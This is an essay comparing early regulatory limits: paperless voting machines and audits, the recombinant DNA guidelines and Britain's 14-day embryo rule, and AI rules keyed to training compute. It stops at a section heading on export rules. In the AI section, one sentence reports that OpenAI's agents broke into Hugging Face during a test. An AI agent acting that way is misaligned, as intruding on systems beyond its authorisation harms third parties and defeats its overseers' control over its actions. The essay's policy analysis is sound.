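In November 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Many Florida counties used punch cards, and officials spent weeks arguing over holes that voters had only partly punched. Congress responded in October 2002 with the Help America Vote Act, which authorised $650 million in quick payments to states and about $3 billion in later grants. Half of the $650 million was for replacing punch-card and lever machines, at $4,000 a precinct.

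States that took the replacement money had to finish replacing their machines by the November 2004 election, or by the first federal election after 1 January 2006 if they had a good reason for delay. They had to repay the money for any precinct they failed to convert. Congress later moved the replacement deadline to 2010, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Help America Vote Act*. Congress kept a separate rule that, from 1 January 2006, every polling place must have at least one machine that disabled voters could use in private.

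The Act let counties keep paper ballots, but it named "direct recording electronic" machines as one way to meet the accessibility rule. These machines, usually touchscreens, save each vote straight to memory. In 2000 about one voter in eight lived in a place that used electronic machines, and by 2006 more than a third did.

The Act also required a "permanent paper record with a manual audit capacity", but voters did not have to see it. Officials accepted machines that could print the contents of their memory after the polls closed. If the software had saved the wrong choice, the printout would repeat the mistake.

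The first federal standards were voluntary and dated from 1990, and laboratories had tested machines against them since 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, written in November 2005, says that observers widely credited the programme with making machines more reliable and accurate. But researchers had found security weaknesses in machines that had passed, because the 1990 standards did not account for how computers, and attacks on them, would develop.

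The new Election Assistance Commission adopted better guidelines on 13 December 2005 (*EAC Adopts 2005 Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, 2005), 19 days before the accessibility deadline. The guidelines would not take effect for another two years, so a county that waited for them would have broken the law.

### The missing votes in Sarasota

In November 2006, Sarasota County, Florida, used paperless touchscreens in a race for the House of Representatives. The Republican, Vern Buchanan, beat the Democrat, Christine Jennings, by 369 votes across five counties. In Sarasota, 18,412 ballots, or 12.9 per cent, recorded no vote in that race, compared with about 2.3 per cent in neighbouring Manatee County.

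The missing votes probably changed the result. At Manatee's rate of missing votes, about 15,000 more Sarasota ballots would have included a vote in the race. Jennings led in the county by 5.5 percentage points, so if those voters had voted like the rest of the county, she would have gained about 830 votes. Laurin Frisina, Michael Herron and two colleagues used a more careful statistical model and found a roughly 90 per cent chance that the missing votes were decisive, according to an abstract posted on Election Updates, a blog by election researchers. They blamed the screen layout, which put the race on the same screen as the contest for governor, where voters could overlook it. Two other Florida counties had put the attorney general's race on the governor's screen, and unusually many voters missed that race too.

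Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the software on a random sample of 115 of the 1,499 machines matched the version Florida had approved (Barkakati 2008, *Elections*). Auditors also cast test ballots in 112 ways, and the machines recorded them all correctly. The auditors thought a machine fault unlikely, but said they could not give absolute assurance because nobody could recreate the election. Some scholars still suspected the machines because missing votes in several Florida counties were correlated with recorded equipment problems. Representative Zoe Lofgren said at a hearing that the reason for the missing votes was not known (Roll Call 2008).

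A paper record that voters had checked would have helped narrow down the cause of the missing votes in Sarasota. Votes that appeared on paper but not in the machines' memory would have suggested a machine fault, while blanks in both would have suggested a problem with the voters or the screen. Paper could not have recovered votes that people never cast, so Sarasota supports the case for better ballot design as much as the case for paper records.

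### The state reviews of 2007

According to Pew, Florida's governor, Charlie Crist, was "motivated largely" by Sarasota when he led his state back to paper ballots. California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had University of California computer scientists examine the state's voting systems, and they found security weaknesses in every system they tested.

In August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from three manufacturers' systems and then reapproved them with conditions, as Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports. Counties with Diebold or Sequoia touchscreens could use only one per polling place on election day, to serve disabled voters, and had to count every vote cast on them by hand. Bowen said the Act had "pushed many counties into buying electronic systems" that nobody had properly tested.

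Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, published her own review that December. She concluded that all the state's voting systems had "critical security failures" and recommended paper ballots counted at a central location (Niquette, 2007, *Brunner declares Ohio's voting systems vulnerable*). Norden (2007), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told a county elections board that the review confirmed flaws experts had already identified. The ACLU of Ohio (2007) warned that a rushed change before the 2008 elections could itself disenfranchise voters.

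California's reviewers found weaknesses in both the touchscreens and the machines that scan paper ballots. The scanners' software was not obviously better written, but officials could recount the paper ballots without using it.

### Software independence

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, who worked at NIST, defined this advantage in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006). They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

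A paperless touchscreen fails this test. If its software records votes for the wrong candidate, every later count uses the same false data. A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots passes because a hand count of the paper can expose the error. A touchscreen that prints a ballot can also pass if enough voters check the printout before casting it.

The definition works as a performance standard because it does not require paper or any other particular design. It also avoids having to establish by long study that complicated software deserves trust, a task at which many Orange Book evaluations failed. The Election Assistance Commission made software independence a requirement in its guidelines in February 2021, more than fourteen years after Rivest and Wack's draft.

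### How many ballots to check

Paper ballots reveal an error only if someone checks them. A risk-limiting audit checks randomly chosen paper ballots and has a known, small chance of confirming a wrong result. The statistician Philip Stark developed the first methods in 2007 and 2008, and Colorado began the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

Suppose the machines report that Garcia beat Smith by 55 per cent to 45, and officials will accept at most a 5 per cent chance of confirming a wrong result. One common method works like this:

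1. Officials start with a score of 1 and draw paper ballots at random.
2. For each Garcia ballot they multiply the score by 1.1, which is her reported share divided by one half. For each Smith ballot they multiply it by 0.9.
3. If the score reaches 20, they stop and confirm the result. If it does not, they keep drawing, and may end up counting every ballot.

If the race was a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally likely. The average multiplier is then (1.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 1, so the score does not rise on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The chance is even smaller if Smith won. If the reported result is right, 100 ballots will typically include 55 for Garcia, and the score will grow by a factor of about 1.65. At that rate, it reaches 20 after about 600 ballots.

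| Reported margin | Ballots needed on average |
|---|---|
| 20 points (60–40) | 150 |
| 10 points (55–45) | 600 |
| 2 points (51–49) | 15,000 |
| 1 point (50.5–49.5) | 60,000 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample needed. The number of votes cast hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of them, so at the same margin, a state with five million voters may need to check no more ballots than a county with 100,000. In a race as close as Buchanan's, the method would require a sample of about 2.5 million ballots, ten times the number cast, so officials would have to count every ballot by hand.

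Officials can check far fewer ballots if their scanners keep a separate record of each one. They compare each sampled ballot with its record, and if they find no differences, they need about 60 ballots for a 10-point margin and 310 for a 2-point margin. According to the Institute for Responsive Government, 49 states now conduct some kind of audit after an election, though many use simpler checks that set no limit on the risk of confirming a wrong result.

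### The return of paper

Paperless machines stayed in use for many years after the 2007 reviews. In the mid-2010s, almost three-quarters of the places that relied mainly on electronic machines still had no paper copy of the votes, according to the Pew Research Center. Most of the shift away from paperless machines since then came between 2016 and 2024.

| Federal election | Votes with a paper record | Basis |
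|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82% | Brennan Center estimate |
| 2020 | 93% | Brennan Center estimate |
| 2024 | 98% | Brennan Center forecast |
| 2026 | 96% | Bipartisan Policy Center forecast |

Election Law Blog quotes the first two figures. The third is from Norden's *Some Good News for Donald Trump* (2024), and the last is from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026). The apparent fall in 2026 probably reflects different ways of counting, since no state is known to have gone back to paperless machines. The official data for 2024, in the Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief US* (2026), count jurisdictions rather than votes, and show that 1.2 per cent of jurisdictions used paperless machines. Sherman (2026) reports that only Louisiana still uses paperless machines, while Ballotpedia's *Voting machines* also lists some in Indiana.

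Nobody has published a reliable total for the cost of replacement. In 2015 the Brennan Center estimated that replacing the country's ageing machines, whether or not they used paper, could cost more than $1 billion. Florida spent about $28 million to replace touchscreens that were mostly about six years old. Georgia bought paperless machines for about $54 million in 2002 and paid $107 million to replace them in 2019.

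### What touchscreens did for disabled voters

Before electronic machines, most blind Americans had to tell another person how they wanted to vote. A touchscreen with headphones and a keypad let them vote alone and in secret. It could also enlarge the text, switch languages and stop anyone from choosing too many candidates.

Paper takes some of this away, because a blind voter cannot check a printed ballot without help or another device. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2005 that state demands for paper might conflict with the federal accessibility rules. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* included an option to let polling places use auditable machines alongside others that had the best available access but less protection against undetected errors.

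Most states adopted the ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot for a scanner to count. Some states provide it mainly for disabled voters, and others, including Georgia, use it for everyone who votes in person. Voters who cannot read the printout may still be unable to check their votes, and many other voters barely look at it.

Georgia's officials think the machines are more accurate than marking ballots by hand. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reports that a check of images of 1.1 million ballots from a June 2026 runoff confirmed all 91 results and traced every discrepancy to hand-marked ballots. Stray marks are a weakness of hand-marked paper. But a check of ballot images cannot show whether a machine printed what the voter chose, so it was bound to find more errors on the hand-marked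 ballots.

### Did the demand for auditability decide the outcome?

Public alarm about votes that nobody could check best explains the first moves back to paper. The touchscreens that Florida and California restricted or discarded were only a few years old, so age cannot explain the change, and both states acted almost a decade before Russian interference in the 2016 election. Cost may have contributed, since one scanner can serve a whole polling place while each touchscreen serves one voter at a time, but the cheapest choice in 2007 was to keep the machines the counties already had.

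After 2016 the other causes mattered more. Russian operatives had probed state election systems, though investigators found no evidence that they changed any votes. Congress gave states $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million more in late 2019. By then many paperless machines were over ten years old. The Brennan Center says the rise to 93 per cent came largely from replacing antiquated machines, often with federal money, and partly from the growth of postal voting in 2020. These causes explain when states bought new machines but not why nearly every state chose machines that produce paper, since a county worried only about age could have bought another paperless model.

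The demand for auditability did less to spread hand-marked ballots. About 70 per cent of registered voters have lived in places that use them since 2016, according to Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term 'Paper Ballots'*, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's figure for 2026 is 69 per cent. Over the same years, ballot-marking devices spread to 27 per cent, mostly replacing paperless touchscreens. So the demand for a record that voters could check probably ended the use of paperless machines, but it left counties free to choose between hand-marked ballots and ballot-marking devices.

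### The four questions

Standards and testing laboratories existed before counties rushed to buy voting machines, but the tests covered reliability and accuracy much more than security. Guidelines that put more emphasis on security came after most counties had chosen their machines. Starting earlier would have helped only if officials had also asked whether anyone could check a machine's count, a question computer scientists were already raising when Congress passed the Help America Vote Act.

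The first standards were based on the assumption that a machine that passed laboratory tests would record votes correctly on election day. The Act relied on the same assumption when it allowed a paper record that voters never saw.

Scanned paper ballots might have become the norm without the reviews, since about half of American voters already used them in 2006. But experience in other countries suggests that paperless machines would not have disappeared on their own. The Netherlands abandoned its voting computers in 2008 after campaigners showed they were insecure, and in 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled against machines whose results ordinary citizens could not check. Brazil has no comparable ruling and has used paperless machines nationwide since 2000.

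Taxpayers had to buy voting equipment twice in less than twenty years to correct the early purchases. Few counties could add a satisfactory paper record without new hardware, whereas website owners could add encryption with new software. Jennings probably lost a seat in Congress, and a House committee dismissed her challenge in February 2008. Louisiana's voters still use paperless machines. State officials have sought new ones for years, but political infighting has delayed them.

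## Genetic engineering and embryo research: early limits that were revised and one that was outflanked

In 1974, within about two years of the first experiments combining genes from different species, some molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments until they could agree on precautions. The US government issued those precautions as guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years.

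Britain's Parliament set another early limit in 1990, when it banned scientists from growing a human embryo for more than 14 days. The limit has not changed, but biologists can now grow embryo-like structures that it does not cover.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

To make recombinant DNA, a scientist uses enzymes to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, often a small ring of bacterial DNA. The scientist then puts the combined DNA into a cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

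Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria would copy. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

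About 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most genetic engineering experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, but that a few should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their scheme into guidelines for the scientists it funded.

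### Matching precautions to experiments

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory and good working habits |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments and care to avoid airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, controlled entry, and lower air pressure so that air flows inwards |
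| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets |

Biological containment used organisms that would die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in people. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals and people to confirm that the strain met this limit.

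NIH's advisers set stricter levels for DNA from species closer to humans, because that DNA seemed more likely to contain viruses that infect people. Copying random fragments of mouse DNA required P3 and EK2. Monkey DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, so stronger physical containment could make up for weaker biological containment, and vice versa. NIH banned a few experiments, including work with genes for powerful toxins and the deliberate release of altered organisms.

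The survival limit was a performance standard, while the rules for rooms were mostly design standards. Both rested on guesses, because nobody had measured how dangerous any of these experiments was.

### Why NIH relaxed the guidelines

NIH's first major revision took effect in January 1979. It exempted about a third of experiments and lowered the requirements for most others. A year later scientists could do most work with K-12 at P1, and within a few more years most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt.

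Some of the evidence came from researchers who had fed the bacterium, K-12, to volunteers and found that it did not settle in their intestines. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in gut infections concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because the bacterium lacked too many of the other traits such a germ needs.

Geneticists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain stretches that animal cells cut out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so a random fragment of animal DNA will rarely produce a working protein in bacteria.

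NIH's own scientists ran the most direct test. Working at P4 containment, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. Mice that ate the live bacteria did not become infected. Some injected preparations did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics objected, fairly, that the experiment tested only one virus in one host. The results also supported relaxing the rules for K-12 much more strongly than for less familiar organisms.

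NIH could act on this evidence quickly because its director could change the guidelines after publishing a proposal and consulting an advisory committee. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. If Congress had written the containment levels into law, each relaxation might have needed another vote.

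The early caution did hinder some research. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was using DNA copied from human cells, which required a P4 laboratory, so the scientists flew to a British military site at Porton Down. Contamination spoiled the work, and they returned with the rat insulin gene instead of the human one. By then Genentech, a new company, and its partners had succeeded with a gene they had built chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently. The guidelines thus favored chemical synthesis, although the insulin gene is short and building it might have been faster anyway.

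### Who chose the questions

Asilomar's organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the question of whether people should alter human genes. The narrow agenda helped the scientists reach agreement in four days and gave NIH questions that experiments could answer. It also meant that the people who wanted to do the research decided which of its risks to consider.

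The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar, with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme that used genetic methods to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the things the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do. American guidelines could not have stopped it. Containment levels are designed to protect against accidents and offer little protection against someone who wants to cause harm.

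Local residents raised some of the questions Asilomar had left out. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. A review board met twice a week that autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city council went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring regular inspections and a biohazards committee.

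Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the necessary trust, and argues that scientists' self-policing played only a small part in making the research governable. The city's universities probably explain more of its commercial success than public trust does, but local rules stricter than NIH's evidently did not drive the industry away.

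### A limit that nobody could reach

The 14-day limit on embryo research began with a 1979 report by advisers to the US health department. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Britain's government set up its own committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended the same limit.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that the 14-day limit stood in for two moral concerns, sentience (the ability to feel pain) and individuality. At around 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks out the future body, and after this stage an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Warnock wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone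 can count up to 14". The committee did not think that an embryo suddenly gained moral status on day 14.

Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which requires scientists to stop growing an embryo after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. At the time, they could keep an embryo alive for only five or six days. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023) notes that the Dutch limit also "effectively did not restrict medical research" when it was introduced.

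In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*, by the British fertility and genetics charity PET, describes how commentators then began to ask whether the limit should change. Thirty-two years after Warnock's report, the law had begun to stop scientists from doing experiments they were capable of.

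### The case for 28 days

Biologists call the period from day 14 to about day 28 of an embryo's development a black box. For later stages, they can sometimes study tissue donated after a miscarriage or an abortion. The embryo starts to form its heart and nervous system during those two weeks, so studying it then might help to explain some miscarriages, heart defects and cases of spina bifida.

The benefits of a longer limit are uncertain. Research on days 7 to 14 is only about ten years old, and an embryo in a dish may not develop as it would in the womb. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, is more sceptical. She points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that scientists once promised embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, and that those who now promise benefits from a longer limit have the most to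 gain from it.

In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, stopped listing the 14-day limit as an absolute prohibition. The limit had been the accepted standard for some four decades, according to the European Institute of Bioethics' *The International Society for Stem Cell Research Drops the 14-day Limit*. The society recommended that committees review longer experiments case by case, where national law allows them. The change had no legal effect in Britain.

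British law has stayed the same despite several recommendations:

- In November 2024 the HFEA, which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research under the 1990 Act, asked the government to extend the limit. Peter Thompson's speech *The Embryo and the Regulator* (2024) explains that the HFEA, which he heads, favoured 28 days. Scientists would have to justify each experiment that went past day 14.
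- In July 2025 a health minister replied that the government had "no current plans" to extend it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).
- In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session, as Parallel Parliament (2026) records.
- In December 2026 the Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, recommended a limit of 30 days.

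The Dutch are also waiting. Their Health Council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, but the cabinet will not respond until after a public dialogue planned for 2027, according to PET's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*.

### Embryo models and the clock

While officials debated the number, biologists developed another way to study early development. Certain stem cells can become almost any tissue, and when mixed under the right conditions, they arrange themselves into structures that resemble embryos. Scientists can make these structures, called stem-cell-based embryo models, without an egg or sperm.

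British law does not explicitly regulate embryo models. A similar gap had appeared earlier because the 1990 Act defined an embryo partly by fertilisation, and the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep had not used fertilisation. They had put the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the Act did not cover human embryos made this way. Parliament hurriedly banned anyone from placing one in a womb, higher courts reversed the ruling, and Parliament widened the definition in 2008. The new wording covers eggs that develop without fertilisation, but embryo models do not start from an egg.

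Even if the Act did cover embryo models, a 14-day limit could let them develop further than embryos. In 2023 scientists at Israel's Weizmann Institute reported a human model that, after eight days of growth, resembled an embryo of about 14 days. The model had in effect started at day 6, so a 14-day limit counted from when the scientists mixed the cells would let it, if it survived, reach the equivalent of day 20.

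The primitive streak is not a reliable substitute for a time limit. The geneticist George Church and colleagues warned in 2017 that scientists might build structures that skip the streak and still develop features that matter morally, such as tissue that can feel pain.

The number of days had worked as a proxy for how close an embryo was to sentience or individuality because all fertilised embryos develop on roughly the same schedule. Structures grown from stem cells can start partway through that schedule or follow a different one, so their age in days doesn't show how close they are to either. AI rules based on training compute similarly depend on compute being a good proxy for danger.

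Supporters of lighter rules can reply that models are not embryos. Nobody has shown that a human embryo model could develop into a baby, and it would be unethical to try. But models are becoming more realistic, and it is hard to explain why a scientist must destroy an embryo at day 14 but may keep a model that closely resembles one.

### Too narrow in Britain, too broad in Australia

Australia's broader definition of an embryo includes things made without fertilisation if they might develop as far as the primitive streak. Regulators there decided that some embryo models met the definition, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that this "effectively halted" the research.

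To avoid both problems in Britain, the Council recommends that Parliament separate models from embryos in law and ban placing a model in a womb. According to PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, the Council also wants to prevent scientists from developing models that can feel pain or have awareness. For everything else, it proposes a regulatory sandbox, in which officials try out rules on a small scale before settling them.

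These bans directly target the feared result. The ban on transfer to a womb is easy to apply, but the ban on pain needs a test for pain in a cluster of cells, and no accepted test exists. Warnock's committee avoided that problem by setting its limit in days. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) reports that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for research on these models.

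For now, British scientists follow a voluntary code that a Cambridge research network and PET published in 2024. When a peer asked about regulating embryo models in July 2025, the government said it had made "no formal assessment" (Parallel Parliament).

### The defence of a fixed number

Thompson describes Warnock's settlement as a bargain in which scientists could do their work so long as the state regulated it tightly. A limit set as a fixed number of days made the bargain easy to understand. People who distrusted scientists did not have to trust a committee to judge each experiment, and scientists knew exactly what was legal.

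The settlement has lasted 36 years through changes of government. The United States, where advisers first proposed the limit, never put it into federal law, and since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Political differences over abortion explain much of that contrast, but British scientists also seem to have gained something from accepting a firm limit.

Extending the limit could damage that trust. People who feared in 1990 that 14 days was only a first step would see an extension as proof. If Parliament moves the limit as soon as scientists reach it, the public may reasonably wonder what would stop it moving again. Smajdor suspects that the limit only signaled that some things were forbidden, even though nobody could yet do them, and was never a real moral constraint.

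Public opinion seems more flexible than this worry implies. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people in Britain, 48 per cent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep the existing limit, 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research, and 23 per cent did not know. Participants in a 2023 public dialogue were open to a modest extension but wanted to keep clear boundaries.

For about the first 25 years, the limit also earned this trust without preventing any research that scientists could otherwise have done. Its popularity in that period is therefore weak evidence about whether the limit is justified now that it does prevent research.

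### A committee's guidelines and Parliament's number

NIH made the first major revision to its guidelines after two and a half years. Parliament has not changed its limit on embryo research in 36 years, including ten in which the limit has restricted research. This is partly because NIH's director could change the guidelines, while only Parliament can change the Act.

The type of disagreement also affected how easily each limit could be revised. NIH's scientists could feed altered bacteria to mice and see whether the mice fell ill, but no experiment can show that 14 days is the wrong moral limit. A committee with the power to change the British limit might have done so sooner, but it would have had to defend a moral choice without Parliament's authority.

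A statute can let ministers change some of its rules by regulation, which needs only a vote in Parliament and not a new Act. Ministers have used regulations to let clinics store embryos for up to 55 years and, in 2015, to allow a technique to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease. Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, suggested in the June 2026 debate that ministers should be able to extend the 14-day limit in the same way. The HFEA's own proposal would set a fixed outer limit of 28 days and let a committee decide how much of that time each experiment needs. This would preserve a number the public can check, but it would not solve the problem of embryo models.

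### The four questions

The NIH guidelines took effect when few laboratories used recombinant DNA and Genentech was two months old. The 14-day limit became law 26 years before anyone grew an embryo for nearly that long. NIH's committee soon had experiments to learn from, but Parliament had no practical experience of the limit until 2016.

NIH assumed that the danger was an accident in a laboratory it funded. Its guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they followed them voluntarily. Parliament assumed that a human embryo would begin with an egg and that its age would show how far it had developed.

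The guidelines may have strengthened K-12's position, because it was the first host with approved weakened strains and the most thoroughly tested. But biologists already knew *E. coli* better than any other organism, so it would probably have dominated early genetic engineering anyway. Companies later moved many products to yeast and hamster cells, so the field was not locked into using it. The 14-day limit probably contributed little to the development of embryo models. They came out of stem cell research, and scientists can make them in large numbers, whereas donated embryos are scarce. British patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 and only 675 in 2019.

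Relaxing the NIH guidelines caused little disruption. Laboratories had spent money on containment they turned out not to need, and some scientists had lost time, but nobody had to replace a product already in use. The losses from the 14-day limit are harder to estimate because nobody has done the experiments it rules out. If those experiments would have led to treatments, most of the loss falls on future parents and children. The limit also restricts what scientists can learn from embryo models, because they need real embryos to check a model's accuracy and have very few from after day 14.

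## AI rules based on training compute, and standards that came late

Warnock's committee set its limit in days because nobody could measure an embryo's moral status. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most powerful AI models had a similar problem, since no test can show how dangerous a model will be before its developer has trained it. They chose a proxy, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

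Developers can easily calculate a model's training compute, and for some years it was a fair guide to what the model could do. They have since found ways to improve models with little additional training compute.

### Estimating a model's compute

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine the prediction. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Engineers therefore use this estimate:

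training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs the strictest oversight. Another two trillion tokens would put the model above that threshold. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so two engineers working in good faith could estimate this model's compute on different sides of the threshold.

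In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the parameters active for that token count in the compute estimate. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion of them per token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. Its training compute was therefore about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting every parameter would give 1.8 × 10²⁵, which overstates the arithmetic performed. But a sparse model usually outperforms a dense one trained with the same compute, so a compute threshold is more lenient toward sparse models.

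### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can also designate models below the line | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| President Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | A lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
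| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code sets out these duties in more detail, including reporting on how easily a model can be monitored. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

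When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. From 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

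Compute appealed to lawmakers for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until it is trained. Large training runs also use thousands of expensive chips, so an outsider can check a developer's figures against its hardware and bills. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies from the rules.

Training compute also predicted capability reasonably well. When EU officials drafted the Act, 90–99 per cent of training compute went to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers who used more compute for pretraining got larger and more capable models.

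### Why compute became a weaker proxy

Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds. The model might write out pages of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. None of this counts as training compute. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act came into force. The following January, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI.

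Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks such as writing code. California's law counts this computation in a model's training total. But if reinforcement learning takes 2 per cent of the total, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold and raise the total by only 18 per cent, while the model may gain far more ability than one would expect from that increase.

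Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its R1 reasoning model, to improve several much smaller models at little cost. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed that June, which covered models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million.

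The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has also fallen. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that relying on this threshold had left unregulated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, the figure includes post-training. Another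 user replied that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a draft federal bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

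The arithmetic partly supports Sacks. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much. A revenue test like California's would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model. McCandlish's disclosure makes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP hard to defend as the only test, and lowering it would help only temporarily, because training will keep getting cheaper.

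### The export rule that changed a chip

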